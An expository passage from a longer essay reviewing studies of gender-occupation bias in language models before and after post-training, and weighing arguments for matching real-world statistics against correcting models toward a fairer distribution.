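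When the model had to choose a gender, it chose women more often after post-training. The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.72 to 3.11), 2.77 times after preference optimisation (1.65 to 4.65) and 3.14 times after the last stage (2.14 to 4.62). All three intervals lie above 1, so the rise over the base model is well supported, but they overlap too widely to establish differences between the stages. The last stage would be expected to change little, because rewarding correct answers does not obviously favour either gender.

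Part of the rise may come from a change in the prompts. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so it was given an unfinished text to continue, while the later copies were given a request. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three quarters of the total rise occurred between the base model and the first fine-tuned copy, where the wording changed.

### The level moves and the pattern stays

An odds ratio of 3.14 changes the percentages by different amounts, depending on where an occupation starts:

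| Female share before | Female share after the odds rise 3.14 times |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

The share of women rises in every occupation, and one that began at 30 per cent now has a female majority. But the occupations stay in the same order, and the odds of a woman in the one that began at 90 per cent are still 171 times the odds in the one that began at 5 per cent. A model can write about many more women and still link particular jobs to particular genders as strongly as before.

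Gadhia and colleagues found this combination in OLMo 3. Occupation had a much larger effect on the worker's gender than training stage did. The odds that the worker was female were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, 7.40 times as high for a nurse, 0.14 times for a programmer and 0.006 times for a carpenter.

The regression behind these figures adds a term for the stage to a term for the occupation:

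ln(odds of a woman) = constant + stage + occupation + education + temperature.

Because the stage term is the same for every job, the equation assumes that post-training shifts all occupations alike, and it cannot test that assumption. Better evidence that the pattern persists comes from the separate rates for each occupation, where the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to receive a female worker. (Under the formula for the best rewarded model, a fixed bonus for female characters in every job would produce just such a uniform shift.)

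In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model also wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would predict, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training. The base model was already above the labour figure for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the 15 were chosen. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour figures as a reference point and do not think models should necessarily match them.

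A model that wrote equally many stories about men and women could still write about them differently. When the prompt stated a gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men more varied, by between 0.69 and 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and indistinguishable from zero after the two later stages. Post-training also made the stories less positive in tone, but the drop was smaller for women.

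### Looking for the cause in the fine-tuning data

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the word counts nor the occupation mentions in the fine-tuning examples account for the shift towards women. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7 per cent. A model that reproduced this ratio would write about women roughly 52 per cent of the time. In most of the 284 occupations they checked, the person mentioned was more often male, so a model that copied those associations would have moved towards men.

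However, the counts do not rule out the data as the cause. The occupation labels came from the users' messages in the example conversations, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to write the answers. If the answers contained more female workers than the requests did, the labels would not show it. The overall word count also does not distinguish a female engineer from an engineer's mother.

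*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied the first OLMo model, an earlier model from the same institute, and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens used to train it. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. For most occupations, the female share was lower in the text than in US labour statistics, so a model with the lowest possible loss on this text would understate women's share of those jobs.

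Thaler and colleagues then generated more than three million texts with the base model and two post-trained versions. One version had supervised fine-tuning only, and the other, called Instruct, had preference training as well. The table gives the change in the female share, in percentage points, from the training text to the model's output:

| Sector | Base model | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
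| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Average of all sectors | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model's gender shares correlated strongly with those in the text but skewed even more male. After post-training, women appeared more often than in the text, and in the Instruct version they were over-represented in most occupations. Women's share rose least in manual trades, but post-training may not have treated those trades differently, because a uniform rise in the odds adds only a few points to a share that starts near zero.

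One of their scores does not show this reversal because it measures only the average distance from equal shares of men and women. It was 0.25 for both the training text and the Instruct model, although the text had too few women for parity and the model mostly had too many.

For this older model, the post-training data offer a partial explanation. The fine-tuning examples were 61 per cent male, a smaller skew than in the pre-training text. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8 per cent among the accepted answers and 20.4 per cent among the rejected ones. Preference training pushes a model towards accepted answers and away from rejected ones, so a model can learn to write about more women even if the accepted answers favour men, provided the rejected answers favour men more. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this happened, but they did not retrain the model on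 altered data to check.

Compared with the actual workforce, the earlier OLMo base model wrote about too few women and the OLMo 3 base model wrote about too many. The models had different training data and were given different prompts. Thaler and colleagues gave the earlier model openings such as "The nurse works", while the OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal story and listed gender among the details to fill in. Neither study can show how much of the difference comes from the training data and how much from the prompt.

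### What older measurements could detect

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), one of the first large comparisons of a model's output with labour data, Kirk, Jun and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model openings such as "The woman works as a" and collected 396,000 completions. For most occupations, the gender shares in the completions were close to US figures. Where they differed, the model's shares were usually closer to parity. The model overstated the share of women by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women hold under a quarter of the posts, and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they hold over three quarters.

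Kirk and colleagues measured how the model distributed each gender across jobs. Their method could not detect a general preference for men or women. They supplied equal numbers of male and female prompts and then rescaled the results to match the real workforce, so they set the overall ratio of men to women themselves.

They also found that women were crowded into fewer occupations. Eight jobs covered half of the completions for women, and sixteen covered half of those for men. Waitress alone made up 14 per cent of the women's jobs. Nurse made up 11 per cent, although only about 4 per cent of working American women are nurses. It may seem odd that a model could be roughly right about the share of nurses who are women and so wrong about the share of women who are nurses, but the two are linked by Bayes' rule:

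P(nurse | woman) = P(woman | nurse) × P(nurse) / P(woman).

If a model mentions nurses far more often than their share of the workforce would predict, the left-hand side will be too high even when P(woman | nurse) is exactly right. There is no reason to expect text to mention jobs in proportion to how many people do them. Kirk and colleagues also kept the software's default settings, which may have contributed because they discard unlikely words and so remove rare jobs.

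Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, tested ten fill-in-the-blank language models against official figures on gender and occupation from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They classed occupations as mostly female, mostly male or balanced (45 to 55 per cent of either gender). A model's descriptive score is the percentage of occupations it put in the same category as the official figures. Its normative score is the percentage it treated as balanced, whatever the official figures were. On the US data, a large version of BERT scored 48.9 on the descriptive measure and 12.5 on the normative one. RoBERTa, a related model, scored 42.8 and 0.3.

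RoBERTa's overall score of 42.8 for matching American labour statistics came entirely from mostly female occupations, and it scored zero on the other two groups. A model that associated every occupation with women would produce the same result. The two French models gave correct answers only for mostly male occupations. A model can therefore partly match labour statistics by consistently favouring one gender, even if it has learned nothing about which jobs men and women do.

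A correlation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an error in the overall level of the shares. In the steering experiment described earlier, Ganguli and colleagues had models fill in a pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations, then correlated the probability of a female pronoun with US employment figures. Without instructions about bias, the correlation stayed near 0.5 for models of every size from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Instructions to avoid stereotypes lowered it to about 0 in the largest models, and instructions to match the statistics raised it nearly to 1. However, the correlation could still be 1 if the probability of a female pronoun were 20 points too high for every occupation. A correlation of 0 can mean equal use of "he" and "she", or mostly neutral pronouns. The instruction to match the statistics also stated the percentages for each job, so it tested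 whether models could follow the numbers they were given, not whether they already knew them.

In the same experiment, more training on human feedback lowered the bias score on BBQ but did not significantly change the pronoun correlation under any instruction. This could be because raters rewarded "unknown" as an answer to an unanswerable question but didn't care which pronoun a nurse received. The study did not measure what raters preferred in either case.

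By 2025, chat models strongly favoured women as characters in stories. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten chat models to begin a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women typically made up between 65 and more than 80 per cent of the characters. Across the ten models, they made up at least 80 per cent in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only five. In stories from the older GPT-2 XL, 82 per cent of the main characters were male. GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in size and training text as well as in post-training, so this contrast is weaker evidence about the effects of post-training than the OLMo studies.

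Chen, Zhan and colleagues also ranked the occupations by gender for each model and compared that ranking with one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with the statistics. Tau was 0.57 for the ratings and 0.54 for the statistics with GPT-4o, and 0.46 and 0.34 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model trained on text might well follow perceptions more closely than employment, since people write about what they notice and expect. Some of the difference may be an artefact, though, because labour statistics often group jobs that the ratings keep apart, such as "writer" and "author", and so cannot reflect any difference between them.

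### Ambiguous sentences and settled ones

In other tests, a model has to work out who a pronoun refers to. For *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) wrote 15 sentences like "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", in which the pronoun could refer to either person, and varied the pronoun and the order of the occupations. Four chat models released in 2023 were on average 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The models mentioned the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time.

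Kotek and colleagues report that the models' choices followed people's perceptions more closely than job statistics and exaggerated both. A model that has to name one person will exaggerate even correct probabilities, so the exaggeration doesn't show that the models had learned the wrong ones.

A control condition supports this reading. When the sentence named the people, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun 97 to 99 per cent of the time, even though half of these items went against the stereotype. Occupation influenced their choices when they had no better evidence, but had almost no influence when the names indicated the answer. The models also often justified their choices with false claims about grammar, a separate problem that should be less common in more capable models.

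WinoBias, an older test, uses sentences that do have an intended answer. In some of them grammar fixes it, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". Kotek and colleagues cite results from Kapoor and Narayanan, who tried the test on the two models behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Model | Wrong when the answer fits the stereotype | Wrong when it goes against the stereotype | Ratio |
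|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% | 3.2 |

GPT-4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the gap between the two error rates shrank from 22 to 18 percentage points. But the ratio between them rose, so reporting only the ratio would make the better model look more biased. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that both models had probably seen WinoBias during training, so they may have done worse on unfamiliar sentences.

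### Associations that remain inside the model

If post-training changes what a model writes, it may or may not change the associations from which the model computes its answers. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both with the same prompts. They had three open chat models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and gave each occupation a score:

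bias = (female completions − male completions) / all completions.

An occupation's score is 1 if every completion makes the person a woman and −1 if every completion makes the person a man. Polarisation is the average distance of the occupations' scores from their mean, with a small rescaling. It measures how much the scores differ between occupations, not the model's overall tendency towards one gender, so a model that made everyone female would have a polarisation of zero.

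The researchers looked inside each model using its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Comparing the activations for pairs such as "woman" and "man" gives a direction v that represents gender. The position of "My friend is a nurse" along v indicates how female the model's internal representation of the nurse is. The original models gave more female completions for occupations that were more female along v.

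Fine-tuning the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias moved Llama 3.1's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17 and sharply reduced its polarisation. Inside the model, the differences between occupations shrank only slightly, and the occupations stayed in almost the same order. Telling the model to describe the person according to 1950s gender roles brought polarisation back to roughly its old level or higher.

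That instruction is weak evidence of hidden prejudice, since a model with a sound knowledge of history ought to be able to follow it. It does show that the fine-tuning had not erased the associations. A further experiment showed that the model used them. For each activation h, Bouchouchi and colleagues subtracted the part that lies along the gender direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

This cut polarisation from 0.44 to 0.08 in the original Llama and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model with the 1950s instruction.

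The fine-tuning also failed to carry over to some ordinary tasks. It reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when Llama wrote short reading exercises for people learning English, but produced no reduction when Llama wrote bedtime stories about the same occupations. Much of the fine-tuning material came from standard bias tests, including BBQ and WinoBias, so a good score on similar items would have been a poor predictor of bias in the stories. Bouchouchi and colleagues recommend testing a model on the task people will use it for.

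Models that read images can also keep an association without expressing it, but their answers shift towards men. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that when a picture left a worker's gender unclear, the models represented nurses, florists and preschool teachers internally as female. When forced to choose, some or most of the models still answered "male". No model represented a worker as male and answered "female". The imbalance was already present in a base model, and post-training amplified it. If most of the nurses in such pictures are women, "male" is the less accurate guess, so maximising accuracy would not produce this bias.

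### Which of these biases are optimal

A direct test would compare a model's probabilities with how often each pronoun follows the same context in its training text. None of these studies did that, and labour statistics cannot take its place. The evidence does allow some narrower judgements:

| Observation | Relation to the objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first OLMo base model links the same jobs to men and women as its text does | Mostly at the optimum | Predicting the text well requires these associations |
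| The same model writes about even fewer women than its text | Cannot be told | The studies counted text and output differently |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make more errors on WinoBias when the answer defies a stereotype | Penalised where grammar fixes the answer | The stereotyped reading is wrong |
| Chat models choose the stereotyped person in an ambiguous sentence | Optimal for the accuracy of a single guess | A reward for pointing out the ambiguity would change the best answer |
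| Post-trained models write about more women | Cannot be told | No one has measured how the examples and rewards treat a character's gender |
| Llama's stories stay polarised after fine-tuning | Not settled by the fine-tuning objective | Its examples were mostly test items, not stories |

The difference in counting matters for the first OLMo model. A sentence about a plumber and his wife added a female word to the count for the training text. If the model wrote the same sentence, Thaler and colleagues discarded it, because they kept only outputs with words of one gender. The training text would therefore look less male than the model's output even if the two were identical. Three of their four sampling settings also favour likely words, which would exaggerate a skew even in a perfectly trained model, though they found that the choice of setting made little practical difference.

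Researchers could make the missing measurement for post-training, at least for open models. They could check whether the accepted answers in OLMo 3's preference data contain more female workers than the rejected ones, occupation by occupation. They could also swap the worker's gender in otherwise identical stories and see whether the people or models that rank answers score one version higher. If they score the woman's version higher by about the same margin in every job, the rise in female characters is part of the best solution to the new objective. If they score both versions the same, the rise must come from the example answers, the wording of the prompts or the training process itself.

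## The case for matching the world as it is

Post-training can move a model's outputs away from both its training text and the actual makeup of the workforce. Some people think any such change makes the outputs worse, even when a developer makes it for moral reasons. They believe a model should describe the world as it is, including the parts people dislike.

Supporters of matching the world as it is argue that people consult a predictor to find out how likely something is. If its probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, they are true of the population they describe. In their view, developers who change those probabilities misinform the people who rely on them, hide inequality from researchers who want to measure it, and put their own values into the answer without telling anyone.

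### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

The most careful defence of accurate estimates concerns courts and banks. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everybody. Suppose preventing a violent crime is worth b to society and detaining a defendant before trial costs c. Detaining someone who would otherwise offend with probability r brings an average benefit of rb − c, and releasing them brings zero. Detention is therefore worthwhile only if

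r > c/b.

If the benefit of preventing a crime, b, is twice the harm of a detention, c, the threshold for the risk r is 50 per cent. Only b and c involve value judgements, since r is a matter of fact. A judge who thinks detention does more harm than others suppose can raise the threshold without changing the estimate of r. But if a developer has already lowered r for some defendants to make the results fairer, the judge no longer knows what the number means.

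In the best example for this view, ignoring a group difference hurts the group it was supposed to protect. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a commercial risk score that did not account for sex. Among people with a score of seven, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A judge who relied on the score would have detained some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

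Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar case against forcing error rates to be equal. The false positive rate, which is the share detained among people who would not have reoffended, tends to be higher in a group with a higher average risk, even when every risk estimate is right and the threshold is the same for all. For the Broward data, they suppose the best threshold is 25 per cent. The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates of black and white defendants would then be to set the threshold at 17 per cent for one group and 31 per cent for the other. Some people below the best threshold would go to jail, and some people above it would go free. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the harm from lenient release would fall largely on the offender's own community.

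### What calibration does and does not guarantee

Corbett-Davies and Goel use a group version of calibration, which requires that each group have the same actual risk at any given score. They value this property but show that a bank could satisfy it while discriminating. A bank might lend only to people whose risk of default it scores below 15 per cent, in a district where half the applicants have a 5 per cent risk and half have a 35 per cent risk. If the bank ignores incomes and scores people by district alone, everyone there gets 20 per cent. The score is calibrated, because 20 per cent of them would default, but the bank turns away the low-risk half along with the rest. American banks once refused loans to black neighbourhoods in much this way, a practice known as redlining.

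*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure but not sufficient. It is necessary because, once a decision-maker has chosen an appropriate threshold, a miscalibrated score has the same effect as applying the wrong threshold to some people. It is not sufficient because a calibrated procedure may still be needlessly inaccurate.

The same gap appears in the nurse example. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.90 after every mention of a nurse is calibrated on its text, even if some passages have already introduced the nurse as Mr Okafor. The accuracy argument is therefore stronger as a case for the most accurate probabilities that the available information allows, which will also be calibrated, than as a case for calibration alone.

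### "Veridical" associations

Much of the evidence that ordinary text contains accurate information about groups comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied GloVe, a set of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers. The numbers depend on which other words appear nearby, in this case across 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors pointing in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity. They gave each occupation word w the score

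s(w) = [average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words] / standard deviation of all those cosines.

Across 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. Caliskan and colleagues called associations like these "veridical", meaning that they reflect the world as it is.

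The correlation shows that the text carries a good deal of information about which jobs women do, but not that the text gets women's share of each job right. The score is not a percentage, so no score corresponds to "80 per cent of nurses".

The same embeddings also placed European-American names closer to pleasant words and African-American names closer to unpleasant ones, with a difference of 1.41 standard deviations. No census figure could confirm this association. Both patterns came from the same text and procedure, and a training objective that rewards fitting the text rewards both. Keeping only the accurate associations requires information from outside the text.

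The work of Caliskan and colleagues supports one premise of the accuracy argument, that text contains facts about groups, but they opposed its conclusion that developers should leave models alone. They used "bias" in a neutral sense, for prior information that any intelligent system needs, and recommended explicit rules of acceptable behaviour for systems that act on what they have learned. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan went further. They defined prejudice as bias that one can identify only by its harmful consequences, and inferred that no algorithm can remove it without knowledge of the society concerned. They also warned that a correlation may have an unobserved cause, "possibly a correctable injustice".

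### Deception, research and hidden values

Some critics of debiasing call it a form of deception. A language model owes its abilities to estimating what is likely to come next, such as "pepper" after "salt and". These critics see "she" after "the nurse said that" as the same kind of inference. They argue that training a model to avoid such inferences on sensitive subjects teaches it to give answers that contradict its own estimates.

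The fine-tuned Llama model described earlier offers some evidence of such a gap. It wrote about men and women more evenly, but its internal associations between jobs and genders barely changed. Whether that is deceptive depends on what the output asserts. If a user asks what share of nurses are women and the model answers "half", the user is left with a false belief, but a bedtime story about a male nurse makes no claim about how many nurses are men. The charge of deception is therefore serious for statements of fact and for probabilities, and much weaker for fiction.

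The worry about hiding inequality also has some basis, since social scientists use the biases of language models as data. *Stereotypical Gender Associations* (Jones et al.) traces gender ideology in English across 200 years, using word embeddings built from published books. If someone had corrected the embeddings first, the results would have reflected the correction rather than the books. But a developer can give researchers an uncorrected model and the public a corrected one, and researchers already have this kind of access through the staged copies of OLMo 3. The needs of research therefore justify preserving uncorrected models, but not showing their output to every user.

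The complaint about hidden values is hardest to answer when a developer changes a model without saying how. Publishing the intended distribution would answer much of it. Leaving the model unchanged also involves choices, because somebody selected the data, the objective and the inputs. In a 2023 rewrite of the paper on risk estimates, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues place less weight on a single threshold and more on the consequences of each policy. They ask designers to recognise algorithms "as encoding policy choices", which makes it hard to present an unadjusted model as neutral.

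### Accurate about text or accurate about people

In the hypothetical occupation described earlier, women hold 80 per cent of the posts but writers use female pronouns 90 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to know about the people in that job needs a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.80. A probability of 0.90 is better only for someone who wants to know what people write, such as an editor restoring a damaged page.

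The comparison with salt and pepper supports the second use. It explains why 0.90 is a good prediction of text, but gives no reason to believe that 90 per cent of the workers are women. If the model is meant to inform users about the world, the accuracy argument is a reason for the developer to change its answer from 0.90 to 0.80, so it cannot also be an argument against all correction.

Text is not a representative sample of the world, partly because people tend to leave out what their readers already assume. Linguists call this reporting bias, and lecture slides by Rudinger (2017) contrast it with the hope of learning about the world from text. Such omissions follow the advice of the philosopher H. P. Grice, quoted in the slides, to give no more information than the occasion requires. Writers have more reason to specify "male nurse" than "female nurse", so anyone who counted only those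 two phrases could conclude that most nurses were men. The size and direction of the distortion vary, and the training text of the first OLMo model understated women's share of most jobs.

A defender of accuracy could accept all this and propose official records as the standard, which would be an improvement for many jobs. But records also come from people, some of whom make biased judgements.

### When the records are wrong

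Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias, which arises when a data set records the outcome of interest imperfectly. Police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests accurately will overstate how likely black defendants are to offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, but they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where researchers think the distortion is smaller.

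*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used medical algorithm with a badly chosen label. The algorithm was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. A model can predict costs perfectly and still misjudge who is ill. This one favoured white patients over black ones, and fewer black patients received the support they needed.

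A simple example shows how far an optimal model can be from the truth. Half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. An assessor marks every man correctly but marks 40 per cent of the qualified women as unqualified. The data then show 50 per cent of men as qualified and

0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30

of women. If a model sees only an applicant's sex, log loss drives it to 0.50 for men and 0.30 for women. For women, the loss looks like this:

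| Probability that a woman is qualified | Expected loss on the assessor's labels | Expected loss on the true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The true answer has a higher training loss than the biased one. Collecting ten times as many records from the same assessor would only make the model settle more firmly on 0.30. A calibration check on those records would not reveal the error, since the assessor did mark 30 per cent of the women as qualified. By the test from the first section, this is a bias at the optimum. It is also a factual error, so anyone who wants the model to match the world must want it corrected.

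### A fairness rule that restores accuracy

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that fairness constraints, which are usually thought to reduce accuracy, can improve it when the data is biased. Their result applies to this example once the model has some evidence about each applicant.

Suppose half of the applicants of each sex have strong applications and half have weak ones. If 80 per cent of the strong applicants and 20 per cent of the weak ones are qualified, then half of the applicants of each sex are qualified, as before. The most accurate rule accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones, and it is right 80 per cent of the time.

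The assessor's errors hide this rule. Only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the strong women have a "qualified" label. Since that is below half, a model trained for accuracy on the labels does best by rejecting every woman. If half of the applicants are women, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Errors counted against the labels | Errors counted against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong men, reject all women | 25% | 35% |
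| Accept strong applicants of both sexes | 26% | 20% |
| Reject everyone | 40% | 50% |

A constraint called equal opportunity requires the rule to accept the same share of men and women among applicants whom the data label as qualified. Accepting the strong applicants of both sexes satisfies it, because 80 per cent of the men labelled qualified are strong and so are 80 per cent of the women. The women's proportion is unchanged because the assessor removed labels from strong and weak women at the same rate. Rejecting all women violates the constraint unless the rule also rejects all the men labelled qualified, which would add many apparent errors. The constrained model therefore has to choose the rule with 26 per cent apparent errors, which is the most accurate in reality.

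The result has conditions. Both groups must have the same true share of qualified people, and the evidence must be equally informative about each. The mislabelling must be random among the qualified members of the disadvantaged group. The proof also assumes unlimited data. Finally, the labels of the advantaged group have to outweigh the distortion. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, η the error rate of the best rule and ν the share of qualified people in that group whom the assessor mislabels. If no records are missing, recovery requires

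(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

along with a similar inequality that rules out accepting everyone. In the example the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.28. If the evidence were weaker, so that the best rule was right only 60 per cent of the time, the left side would be −0.04, and the constrained model would reject every applicant.

Blum and Stangl also allow some people's records to be missing. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that recovery in this setting succeeds if and only if the conditions hold. They extend the result to noise that varies from person to person, and to arbitrary data, provided the most accurate rule is fair and sufficiently robust.

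Equalised odds is a stricter constraint that requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and it would forbid the accurate rule. That rule accepts 20 per cent of the men and 37 per cent of the women whom the assessor labelled unqualified. The rate is higher for women because many of the women given that label are qualified. An auditor using the same labels would report that the rule was too lenient towards women.

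Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, because it fails when records of qualified people are missing. If half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and everyone's qualifications are obvious, but half of the qualified women are missing from the data, an accurate rule accepts half of the men and only a third of the remaining women, which violates demographic parity. Demographic parity does work in the assessor example, where every applicant is in the data. Sharma and Deshpande derive general conditions under which it works.

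A developer who knows the assessor's error rate can reweight the data instead. Counting each woman with a "qualified" label about 2.3 times raises the share of women counted as qualified to 50 per cent, the same as for men, and restores the accurate rule. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when some records are mislabelled and others are missing. In their example, the two distortions cancel in the overall percentage, so the weight is 1 and the data stay the same.

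Every remedy here depends on equal shares of men and women being qualified, which the labels cannot confirm. An unbiased assessor would produce identical data if only 48 per cent of strong women and 12 per cent of weak women were qualified. Imposing equal opportunity would then raise the true error rate from 25 to 26 per cent, whereas failing to impose it when the assessor is biased would raise the rate from 20 to 35 per cent. These figures favour the constraint, but others could favour leaving it out. To find out whether the assessor is biased, developers need evidence from another source, such as a second assessment of a random sample. Blum and Stangl mention crimes for which different groups have similar rates of offending but very different rates of arrest.

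### When biased selection flatters the people it excludes

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that training on data from a prejudiced decision-maker can make a model biased in the opposite direction when the decision-maker controls who enters the data set but not how the outcome is measured.

Suppose a group of men and a group of women have identical CVs and the same average chance of succeeding in a job, 50 per cent. At interview, a manager learns more about each person and can tell that their individual chances are spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent. The manager hires men whose chance exceeds 50 per cent but holds women to a standard of 60 per cent. The developer sees the CVs and not the interviews. What the algorithm learns depends on the label:

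| What the algorithm predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only the people hired | 65% | 70% |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 50% | 33% |
| Hired and successful, with everyone else counted as a failure | 33% | 23% |

A manager who is prejudiced against women holds them to a higher standard, so the women hired perform better on average than the men, and an algorithm trained on the performance of the people hired favours women. This advantage grows with the manager's prejudice. Rambachan and Roth call the effect bias reversal. If the algorithm instead learns to imitate the manager's decisions, or treats the people the manager rejected as failures, it reproduces the prejudice.

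They illustrated both effects with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, keeping only stops that led to a search. They then deleted some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models that predicted the search itself placed more of them there.

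Bias reversal occurs only if the decision-maker knows something the developer doesn't and the outcome is measured fairly. If the manager also wrote unfair performance reviews, label bias would return. The effect can also change direction when the algorithm has no access to group membership and cannot infer it.

An algorithm that reverses a prejudice can also be inaccurate. In the first row of the table, the algorithm's estimates are too optimistic for both sexes, since the true figure is 50 per cent for each, and the error is larger for women. None of the three labels gives the right answer. Anyone who corrected the first algorithm on the assumption that it was biased against women would make its error worse, so a developer needs to know how the data were produced before deciding which way to adjust.

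Language models seem closer to the imitation case. A base model learns to predict what people chose to write, much as the second algorithm learns to predict whom the manager chose to hire. If writers avoid describing women as surgeons, the model learns to avoid it too.

### Accurate and still contested

A professional register could show almost exactly what share of a country's nurses are women, and a model that gave a different figure when asked would be wrong. The accuracy argument succeeds for questions like this, where the record is good, and the objections about text, labels and selection do not apply.

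People who agree that a figure is accurate may still disagree about how to use it. Car insurers may charge men more because men have more accidents, which economists call statistical discrimination. A careful male driver may object to this without disputing the accident figures. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are partly the product of past social and economic discrimination, but argue that this does not make the estimates inaccurate. They say it would be misleading to call an algorithm unfair "for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns". They leave it to policymakers to decide what to do about the differences, and allow that a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time.

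That division of labour works for a court or a bank because somebody else can choose the threshold after the algorithm has produced the estimate. A chat model writing a story about a nurse has no separate step for that choice. It has to make the character a woman or a man, or leave the sex unstated. Even a perfectly accurate estimate that 80 per cent of nurses are women doesn't determine whether the model should make every nurse a woman, make eight in ten of them women, or alternate between the sexes.

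## The case for correcting the model toward a fairer distribution

People who want developers to correct a model can accept that it accurately describes its training text, or even the workforce, but they deny that accuracy is a reason to repeat the pattern. Women hold most nursing jobs partly because of how societies have treated men and women, so a model that writes nearly every nurse as a woman repeats the results of an old injustice in new text. If the model has millions of users, it also does representational harm, the harm that comes from how it depicts a group.

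Supporters of correction add that the training objective has no moral authority. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir explain in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that developers train models to fill in missing words because any existing text supplies both the question and the answer, so nobody has to pay people to label examples. Developers chose the objective because it was cheap and it worked, and neither reason implies that its best solution is fair.

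### Taking gender out of word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made an early case for correction. They studied word2vec, a set of word embeddings built from Google News articles. Subtracting one word's vector from another's can solve analogies. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but it is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

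"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" generated 150 pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half of the workers judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

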